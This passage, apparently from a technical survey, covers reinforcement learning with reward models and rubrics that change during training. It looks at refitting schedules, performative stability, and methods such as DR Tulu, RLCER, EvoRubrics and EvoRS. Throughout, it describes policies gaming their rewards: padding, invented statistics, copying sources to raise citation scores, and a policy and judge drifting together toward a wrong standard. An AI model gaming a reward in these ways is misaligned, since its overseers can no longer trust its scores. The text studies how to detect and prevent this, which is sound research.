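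The remedy is to refit the reward model more often. Four rounds with $k=2$ reach the peak, while one round with $k=8$ does not, even though both involve the same amount of optimization. Using fewer labels per refit doesn't necessarily make the result worse. Suppose the labels have random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 1,000 labels per refit and $k=4$, the policy ends up scattered around the peak with a standard deviation of about 0.13. With 250 labels per refit and $k=1$, which uses labels at the same overall rate, the policy's standard deviation is about 0.10. But a neural reward model may need far more than 250 labels to learn anything, so in practice a developer can't keep dividing the labels into smaller batches.

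### Stable points and old data

Economists and computer scientists study this kind of loop under the name *performative prediction*, after a 2020 paper by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues. A prediction is performative if it changes what it predicts, as when a traffic forecast sends drivers to other roads. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. In the example, the stable model is the flat line at $m=4$. Repeated refitting reaches a stable point if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model, here when $k$ is below 8.

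Training can settle at a stable point that is not the best one available. If the true value had a second, higher peak at $m=12$, a policy that started at 0 and took small steps would settle at the first peak. The reward model would be accurate on everything the policy produced, so audits of current outputs would find nothing wrong.

Training the reward model on old comparisons as well as new ones can stop the policy from oscillating. Suppose the policy restarts from $m=0$ in every round, as in the most robust runs of Wolf and colleagues, and $k=4$. If the developer fits the line only to the latest outputs, the policy alternates between 4 and 0, because the line fitted at 0 sends it to 4 and the line fitted at 4 is flat and leaves it at 0. If the developer pools equal amounts of data from all rounds, the overshoots are averaged, so the policy goes to 4, then to 2, and stays there. The policy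 at 2 is also the best one under a penalty of that strength relative to the original policy.

Pooling is harmful, however, if the policy continues from where it was. With $k=2$, old outputs keep the slope positive after the policy has passed the peak. The mean is 2 after one round, 3.5 after two, 4.6 after three and 7.0 after nine. By then, more than half of the gain in true value is gone. Fitting only the latest outputs would have brought the mean safely to 4.

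The conflict arises because a straight line can't fit both the old and new outputs. A scorer with a $z^2$ term would learn the true curve from the pooled data, and more data would only help. How much old data to keep therefore depends on whether reward models are flexible enough to represent human preferences, on which Ackermann et al. and Ge et al. disagreed. Pooling worked in Wolf et al.'s experiments, but that result is consistent with either answer because the policies restarted from the supervised model.

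### Evidence from imitation learning

Refitting a discriminator while the policy trains is standard in robotics research, where it has a reputation for instability. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) studied simulated robots that learn from demonstrations in this way, and found training prone to instability and very sensitive to its settings. In its experiments, the method worked only when a penalty on large discriminator gradients limited how sharply the learned reward could differ between similar inputs. A later study of more than 500,000 trained agents confirmed that such limits help, but found that more ordinary regularization often works equally well.

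Wiliński and colleagues, by contrast, saw no instability from refitting. Their discriminator has few weights and can't change very sharply, whereas the robots' discriminators were neural networks. The robots also had to plan over many steps, so each learned to predict future rewards, and every refit of the discriminator made those predictions outdated. A language model that gets one score for a complete answer has less to relearn after each refit.

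### Forgetting, shifting scales and stale scores

A reward model trained only on recent outputs can become inaccurate on earlier ones. For example, the best line at $m=8$ has a slope of −1, which is right for the outputs there but ranks nearly every pair from the starting policy incorrectly. This would matter if the policy restarted or drifted back. Wiliński and colleagues give the initial data and the recent data equal total weight to guard against this, and *DeepSeekMath* also keeps some older data in the training set. Rescoring a held-out set of old comparisons after each refit would detect the problem with little compute.

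A new version of a reward model can also shift or rescale its scores. If a refit adds two points to every score, GRPO's advantages don't change, but PPO's value function still predicts the old level. Every sampled output then looks two points better than expected, and PPO reinforces whatever the policy produces until the value function adjusts. If the refit instead doubles the gaps between scores, a fixed KL coefficient restrains the policy only half as strongly.

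Christiano and colleagues normalized the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, which removes an overall shift. They also chose policy-gradient algorithms because these cope better with a changing reward. For the robots, they adjusted the bonus for varied behavior, since an agent that has stopped exploring may not detect a change in the reward. Normalization does not fully correct a pairwise reward model, because the model's zero point can shift by a different amount for each prompt. PAR removes those shifts too by subtracting the score of a saved reference answer to the same prompt.

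Scores in stored data go out of date whenever the reward model is retrained. Blondé and colleagues reuse old experience many times and recompute its reward with the latest discriminator whenever they draw it from storage. Wang, Wu and colleagues also rescore each batch after updating the reward model and before updating the policy.

Scoring a GRPO group with two versions of the reward model can ruin an update. Suppose the old version scores four of a group's eight answers and the new version, which adds two points to every score, scores the other four. If the real differences in quality have a standard deviation of 0.3, the advantages have a correlation of only about 0.29 with quality and mostly reflect which version scored each answer. A developer who generates and scores outputs on many machines at once has to make sure that the same version scores every answer in a group.

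Like a stored score, PPO's value function reflects rewards from earlier updates, but rescoring can't update it. This may be why frequent refits gave worse results in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments. The calculation above favors frequent refits, but it leaves out the value function, which PPO must relearn after each refit. With PPO, each round has to be long enough for the value function to recover and short enough that the policy stays within the range where the reward model is accurate.

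## Judges and rubrics that change with the policy

Retraining a reward model changes millions or billions of weights, and a developer can only find out what changed by scoring outputs with the old and new versions. Changes to a written rubric are easier to inspect. If a new version of the rubric adds a line about invented statistics, anyone on the team can read it, check how outputs score on it, and delete it if it does harm.

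However, a new rubric criterion can change what the judge measures, as well as how accurately it measures it. Suppose a judge grades essays for clarity and has started to overrate essays with many headings. Telling it to ignore headings corrects the measurement, because clarity is still the goal. A criterion that requires three counterarguments changes the goal. That may be an improvement, but agreement with people's earlier judgments can't show whether it is.

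The scores also depend on which judge model applies the rubric, because different judges can interpret the same text differently. Someone who has read the rubric therefore still needs to check the scores.

### Criteria drawn from current outputs

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, first released in November 2025, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for information and write long reports with citations. Before training, they ran a web search on each question and had a language model, GPT-4.1, write initial criteria from the results. These criteria stay in force for the whole run. Each training step then adds to them:

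1. The policy writes several answers to a question.
2. GPT-4.1 reads the answers, the search results behind them and the existing criteria, and proposes new criteria. Positive ones describe strengths or newly found facts. Negative ones describe faults, such as copying a source word for word to get a better citation score.
3. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, grades every answer on every criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1. The main reward is the weighted sum of these grades, divided by the sum of the positive weights.
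4. The algorithm deletes any added criterion on which all the answers got the same grade. It keeps a limited number of the others, choosing those with the largest standard deviation.

Adding a criterion changes the weight of the others. With four equally weighted criteria, an answer that meets all of them scores 1. If GPT-4.1 adds a fifth criterion that the answer doesn't meet, the score drops to 0.8, and each old criterion now counts for 20% of the total instead of 25%. The mean reward can therefore fall while the answers improve.

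To show the effect of the added criteria, Shao and colleagues trained a model on a single request, to write a survey of retrieval-augmented generation (in which a language model looks up documents before answering). The initial rubric only required the answer to mention the first paper on the technique. Some answers unexpectedly consisted of Python code that was supposed to generate the survey. In the run with evolving rubrics, GPT-4.1 detected this and added criteria against irrelevant code, and such answers became less common than in the run with the fixed rubric. This shows that the method can catch a fault nobody anticipated, but it gives little evidence of how a good fixed rubric would have done, because the one in this experiment was deliberately minimal.

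Evolving the criteria had a modest benefit in full-scale training. Removing them lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points over 2,500 steps, though the gap was still widening. For comparison, the complete reinforcement learning stage raised the average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. The quality of the initial criteria also mattered. In shorter runs with fixed rubrics, the average rose from 54.7 before training to 55.6 with criteria that a model wrote from memory, and to 56.7 with criteria based on a web search.

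The method doesn't require a judge stronger than the policy. Shao and colleagues replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model they had built the policy from. After 1,000 steps, the average had risen by 4.4 points, compared to 5.7 with the GPT models. A rubric writer has an advantage even if it is no more capable than the policy, because it can compare several answers to the same question.

The method's weak point is its rule for keeping criteria, which tests whether a criterion separates the current answers but not whether it separates good answers from bad ones. For yes-or-no grades, the standard deviation is largest when half the answers meet the criterion, whether it concerns factual accuracy or bullet points. The algorithm also deletes a negative criterion as soon as it succeeds, because all the answers then get the same grade on it. For example, the criterion against code disappears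 once no answer contains code, and if code returns later, GPT-4.1 has to detect it again.

### Criteria that must predict correct answers

A stricter test is possible when the final answers can be checked. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced RLCER, which uses written criteria to reward the reasoning in solutions to math problems. One model both solves the problems and writes the criteria, such as avoiding irrelevant detours. A separate, frozen model checks whether each solution meets each criterion.

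A criterion is valid only if, among the sampled solutions to the same problem, some meet it and others don't, and meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with a correct final answer. The model earns one reward for correct answers and for reasoning that meets the valid criteria, and another for the share of its proposed criteria that are valid. The second reward trains it to write better criteria as its solutions change.

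When Sheng and colleagues removed the reward for valid criteria, the correlation between criteria and correct answers stayed flat, and the criteria became increasingly easy for the policy to satisfy. With the reward, the correlation rose and the policy's score for reasoning fell. The falling score was a good sign, because the criteria had become more demanding and accuracy was higher.

The overall gains were small. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 48.3% across seven benchmarks with RLCER and 46.9% with a reward for correct answers alone. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 42.9% and 42.1%, respectively.

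In another run, Sheng and colleagues removed the direct reward for correct answers, and accuracy still improved. Random rewards didn't produce this improvement, so the criteria carried information. But the run still depended on the answer key to determine which criteria were valid.

The correlation test can also let through irrelevant criteria. Suppose four of a problem's eight sampled solutions are correct, and four meet a criterion unrelated to correctness. The correlation will exceed 0.2 by chance 24% of the time. Even a real correlation can mislead. Solutions that never recheck a step may be correct more often because the model only rechecks when it runs into difficulty, and rewarding solutions for not rechecking would then discourage a useful habit. Recomputing the correlation on new solutions gives some protection, because a criterion stops counting if it no longer correlates with correctness.

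### A rubric writer trained against the policy

Essays and medical advice often have no answer key. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, therefore train a rubric writer on other signals. The policy and the rubric writer share one base model, and each has its own small set of added parameters. For every question, the policy writes several answers and the rubric writer produces several rubrics. A frozen judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores every answer with every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score over all the rubrics, and a rubric earns a weighted sum of four rewards:

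| Reward for the rubric | How the method measures it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | Standard deviation of the answers' scores |
| Diversity | How much the criteria differ in meaning from one another |
| Alignment | Similarity to a rubric prepared in advance, as rated by the judge |
| Constructiveness | How much the policy's answers improve on the prepared rubric after it revises them using the new one |

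To prevent saturation, the discrimination reward favors new criteria whenever the policy has learned to meet the old ones. By itself, it would also favor any arbitrary feature that half the answers have. The alignment and constructiveness rewards limit this by tying the new rubrics to the prepared ones.

Ding and colleagues also describe a version they call fully self-supervised, which uses no prepared rubrics. It drops the alignment reward and measures whether a revised answer scores higher than the original on the same rubric that guided the revision. They report meaningful gains here too.

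The change gives the rubric writer an incentive to choose criteria that are easy to meet by adding something to the answer. Suppose half of the answers end with a one-sentence summary, and half give the right dose of a medicine. Scores from a rubric that checks only for the summary have a standard deviation of 0.5, as do scores from one that checks only for the right dose. After revision, every answer has a summary, so the summary rubric earns an improvement of 0.5. If the policy corrects only half of the wrong doses, the dosage rubric earns 0.25. Training would then favor rubrics about summaries.

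This version also relies on outside supervision, because DeepSeek-V3.2 still decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The same model is the judge in the evaluation, so a policy that has learned the judge's particular preferences would also get higher final scores.

### Changing how the scores are computed

Adding a criterion may not fix a rubric if the fault is in how the scores are combined. Suppose an essay with invented statistics averages 0.9 across six equally weighted criteria, while an honest but less polished one averages 0.7. The developer adds a seventh criterion for supported facts, on which the first essay scores 0.3 and the second 0.9. The averages are now 0.81 and 0.73, so the essay with invented statistics still scores higher. If the developer instead multiplies the original average by the score for supported facts, the results are 0.27 and 0.63, and the honest essay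 scores higher.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRS*, let a language model make both kinds of change during training. They distinguish three ways in which a reward can fail:

- *Validity* fails when the policy learns to hack the reward.
- *Coverage* fails when the policy starts to produce something that the reward system doesn't assess.
- *Informativeness* fails when the scores saturate.

All of a prompt's outputs can get the same score because of the rubric's criteria or because of the type of score used. Li and colleagues scored outputs from the beginning and from step 120 of a run with a fixed rubric for each prompt. Between those points, the share of prompts whose outputs all got the same score rose from 19% to 53% with a yes-or-no checklist, but fell from 50% to 34% with scores on a continuous scale. A developer who saw only the checklist results might have rewritten the criteria,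 when changing the type of score would have helped more.

The reward in EvoRS is a small program that the researchers call a Reward-DAG (for "directed acyclic graph", a set of steps connected without loops). Some steps score an output with a rubric, a checklist or a list of faults, and others add or multiply the results. It starts as a single rubric with continuous scores. A fixed model, Qwen3.5-27B, does the scoring throughout, and every five training steps GPT-5.4 considers whether to revise the program:

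1. It reads recent outputs along with the scores from each part of the program, and looks for a failure and its likely cause.
2. It proposes several limited changes, each of which produces a candidate program.
3. The system runs the current program and all the candidates on the same stored outputs. By default, it picks 12 prompts, some with low scores, some with high scores, some with widely spread scores and some at random.
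4. It rejects candidates that cause errors, clearly weaken any of several measures of reliability or squeeze the scores together.
5. It adopts the best remaining candidate, or keeps the current program if none is better. A record of all the attempts guides later revisions.

The comparison on stored outputs also shows how each revision changes the scores. One revision for roleplay raised the stored outputs' mean score from 0.631 to 0.639 and the within-prompt standard deviation from 0.077 to 0.084. A developer can use such figures to account for the change in scale when plotting reward over the whole run.

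According to the log of the writing run, GPT-5.4 added criteria specific to each prompt at step 5. At step 15, it added a penalty for leftover template text, unsupported figures and padding, and multiplied the main score by it. At step 50, the system rejected a harsher penalty for generic text because it shrank the score differences between answers. At step 55, GPT-5.4 tightened the existing penalty because answers with unfilled placeholders were still getting full marks.

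Stored outputs can't show what the policy will do next. A new penalty may score every existing answer correctly and still push the policy toward a fault that none of them has. The system can only detect such a fault after the policy has begun to produce it, at the next revision or later.

### Results on writing and roleplay

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 120 steps on each task with EvoRS and four other reward systems. They measured quality on the WritingBench benchmark and on CoSER, a benchmark in which the model acts out scenes with several characters. They also counted known shortcuts, such as invented authority or padding, and serious omissions, such as not delivering the kind of text requested. For roleplay, they report shortcuts as a rate per turn of dialogue.

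| Reward system | Writing quality | Shortcuts | Omissions | Roleplay quality | Shortcuts | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9 | 7.7% | 27.8% | 60.9 | 6.1% | 13.0% |
| One fixed rubric per task | 56.3 | 13.8% | 21.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% | 16.0% |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 14.7% | 29.5% | 60.0 | 8.5% | 22.0% |
| DR Tulu's evolving criteria | 56.2 | 11.0% | 23.9% | 59.6 | 9.6% | 18.0% |
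| Criteria written for each pair of outputs | 56.4 | 10.1% | 31.1% | 58.6 | 8.8% | 15.5% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 19.9% | 65.7 | 5.3% | 10.0% |

Training with EvoRS improved the model's score by 2.107 points in writing and 4.767 points in roleplay. The roleplay result is much stronger, because every other reward system made the model worse there. EvoRS also won 145 of 194 matched roleplay scenes against the system that gives each prompt a fixed rubric. In writing, it won 502 comparisons with that system, lost 463 and tied 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

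Li and colleagues also used language models to judge the final quality, averaging scores from GPT-5.6-Terra, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, none of which had taken part in training. All three ranked EvoRS first on both tasks, but in writing GPT-5.6-Terra scored it only 0.2 points above the untrained model, while the other two scored it about 3 points above. These scores don't suggest that GPT-5.6-Terra favored EvoRS, even though GPT-5.4, a model from the same company, had designed the reward.

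People played a small part in the evaluation. They labeled shortcuts in 60 outputs and agreed with two of the auditing models on 88% to 90% of them. They also ranked the answers to 20 prompts and agreed with the models' combined ranking on 71% of pairs. They did not compare the final policies.

Some of the roleplay evidence doesn't depend on any judge. Repeated sentences fell from 7.0% before training to 1.1% with EvoRS, but rose to 15.8% with the fixed rubric for each prompt. The shortcut counts are less conclusive because Li and colleagues defined the categories from the untrained model's outputs, so a new kind of exploit that appeared only during training would not be counted.

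### Did the reward have to keep changing?

Li and colleagues used the final reward program from the EvoRS run to train a new policy from the first step. They also removed parts of the revision process.

| Version | Writing | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|
| Full EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 |
| Final program used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| Revisions can change only the criteria | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| No selection among candidates | 57.0 | 62.5 |
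| No rejection of updates | 56.8 | 63.9 |
| No record of earlier revisions | 56.9 | 62.4 |

The final program was the product of all the earlier revisions, yet the roleplay policy trained with it was slightly worse than the untrained model. Li and colleagues conclude that even a comprehensive fixed reward can't stay reliable throughout training.

This is the best direct evidence for a changing reward, but other explanations are possible. The final program was fitted to late outputs, so it may have been a poor guide for an untrained policy. In that case, the order of the rewards would matter, but they wouldn't have to respond to each policy. One could test this by recording the whole sequence of programs from one run and using it, unchanged, to train another policy. If that worked as well as EvoRS, the benefit would come from the sequence and not from continual diagnosis.

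The writing results also weaken the general conclusion. On the writing task, the fixed final program produced fewer shortcuts than full EvoRS (5.4% against 6.5%), and its quality score was only 0.7 points lower. The reported uncertainty covers differences between test prompts but not between training runs, so chance differences between runs could account for some of the gaps in the table. The 5-point gap in roleplay is large, however.

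The advantage was also smaller with a larger policy. EvoRS raised Qwen3-8B's roleplay score by 1.8 points over the untrained model, compared with 4.8 points for the smaller model. Every run in these comparisons included at most 24 revisions, so it is unknown whether the process would keep working over thousands of steps.

### When the policy and the judge learn together

In the methods above, a frozen model applies the criteria. Other developers train the judge too, or use the policy itself as the judge. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), an early example, started with a model trained on human examples, including examples of how to grade. The model wrote several answers to each prompt and graded them, and the researchers then trained it to prefer its higher-graded answers. They repeated the process with the updated model and reported that it became better at both writing and judging.

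Moonshot AI's 2025 report on its language model Kimi K2 describes a critic that uses written rubrics to compare the policy's answers to open-ended requests. During training, the developers keep updating the critic on the policy's current answers to problems with verifiable solutions, which is meant to improve its judgment of subjective qualities too. *RLAnything* (2026) trains both the policy and the reward model and also adapts the tasks. The policy learns from the final outcome and from the reward model's grades for individual steps, and consistency between these signals helps train the reward model.

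Training the judge lets it keep up with the policy, but the two can also come to agree on a wrong standard. A simple example shows how. Suppose every answer has either style A, which is better, or style B. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy writes A and $q$ the probability that the judge prefers it. The policy moves toward the style that the judge prefers, and the judge gradually comes to favor the style that it sees most often:

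$$\operatorname{logit} p_{t+1} = \operatorname{logit} p_t + \tfrac12(2q_t-1), \qquad \operatorname{logit} q_{t+1} = \operatorname{logit} q_t + \tfrac12(2p_t-1),$$

where $\operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The policy starts out using both styles equally, and the judge has a slight preference for B.

| Round | Policy writes A | Judge prefers A | Judge approves of the policy's style |
|---|---|---|---|
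| 0 | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| 10 | 29% | 29% | 59% |
| 20 | 1% | 1% | 98% |

The approval rate rises from 50% to 98% while the answers get worse. If the judge had started with a slight preference for A, the approval rate would have risen in exactly the same way. The equations don't include the fact that A is better, so nothing inside the loop can distinguish the two outcomes.

An *outside anchor* is a source of information about quality that doesn't depend on the current policy or judge. Suppose the anchor in the example is a set of checked answers that adds 0.1 to the judge's log odds for A in every round. If it is used from the start, both the policy and the judge end up at A. If it is introduced after round 20, it is too weak, because the policy's outputs now pull the judge toward B by about 0.49 per round, and the anchor would need to add about 0.5 to overcome this. In such a loop, it is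 therefore much easier to prevent the policy and judge from settling on the wrong standard than to correct them afterward.

Real judges don't simply favor whatever is common, so the failure in the example is possible but not inevitable. A model may detect a bad answer even if it often writes similar ones. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, and comparing eight answers can reveal an error in one of them. These advantages could allow real improvement for some time, but they don't correct a false assumption that affects both the model's answers and its judgments.

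### Do the reported successes contradict this argument?

Several methods reportedly work without outside supervision. Each of them nonetheless uses information from outside the loop:

| Method | What the loop supplies | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding models | Answers and grades | Human examples for the first round |
| DR Tulu with Qwen3-8B as judge | Answers | Frozen judge and rubric writer, search results |
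| RLCER without a direct reward for correct answers | Solutions and criteria | Answer key, frozen verifier |
| EvoRubrics without prepared rubrics | Answers and rubrics | Frozen DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge |

A loop may still need an anchor, but these results show that the anchor can be fairly modest. DR Tulu improved with a judge no stronger than the model its policy started from, and in one of its runs, RLCER needed the answer key only to filter criteria.

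Different kinds of anchor can also correct different mistakes. Human examples collected before training don't cover faults that appear later. A frozen judge can't shift toward the policy's errors, but it keeps the errors it started with. An answer key stays correct however much the policy changes, but it can only be used on problems that have one.

For a critic like Kimi K2's, accuracy on checkable problems may carry over to other requests that need general skills, such as noticing a contradiction or a missing step. It probably carries over less to judging qualities that never affect a checkable result. A math answer's correctness doesn't depend on its tone, so training on math gives the critic no direct information about how to judge tone.

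A developer could test the argument directly by building on the experiments with planted judge biases. The developer could give a judge a known preference for self-praise and train it together with a policy, once with an anchor and once without. If the judge lost the bias in the run without an anchor, that would be evidence against the argument. The developer could also limit the anchor to math problems and measure whether the bias in judging essays disappears.

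### Anchoring the policy with outside data

A developer can also anchor the policy directly by including outside data in its training set. This is most natural when a generative model is retrained in rounds on a selection of its own outputs. Suppose a flawed pattern occurs in a share $p$ of outputs. In each round, a judge keeps the better of two outputs, and the pattern raises an output's score enough to beat an otherwise equal output with probability $s$. A share $\lambda$ of the next training set comes from outside data that never contains the pattern. If the model reproduces its training set exactly, the pattern's share in the next round is

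$$p_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\big[p_t^2 + 2p_t(1-p_t)\,s\big].$$

A value of $p$ is *stable* if the process returns to it after a small disturbance. When the pattern is worth one point under the Bradley–Terry model, $s$ is 0.73, which gives these stable values:

| Outside data in each round | Share of outputs with the pattern in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 76% |
| 20% | 46% |
| 30% | 7% |
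| 32% or more | 0% |

With 10% outside data, the process is stable, but about three quarters of the outputs are flawed. Removing the pattern requires enough outside data to outweigh the judge's preference for it, which means a share $\lambda$ of at least $1-1/(2s)$.

The outside data would also eliminate a good pattern that it didn't contain. If the model found a better way to explain something, and the judge correctly preferred it by one point, a training set that was one-third outside data would still remove it. But an answer key or fresh human comparisons can support a new pattern if it is better and reject it if it is worse.
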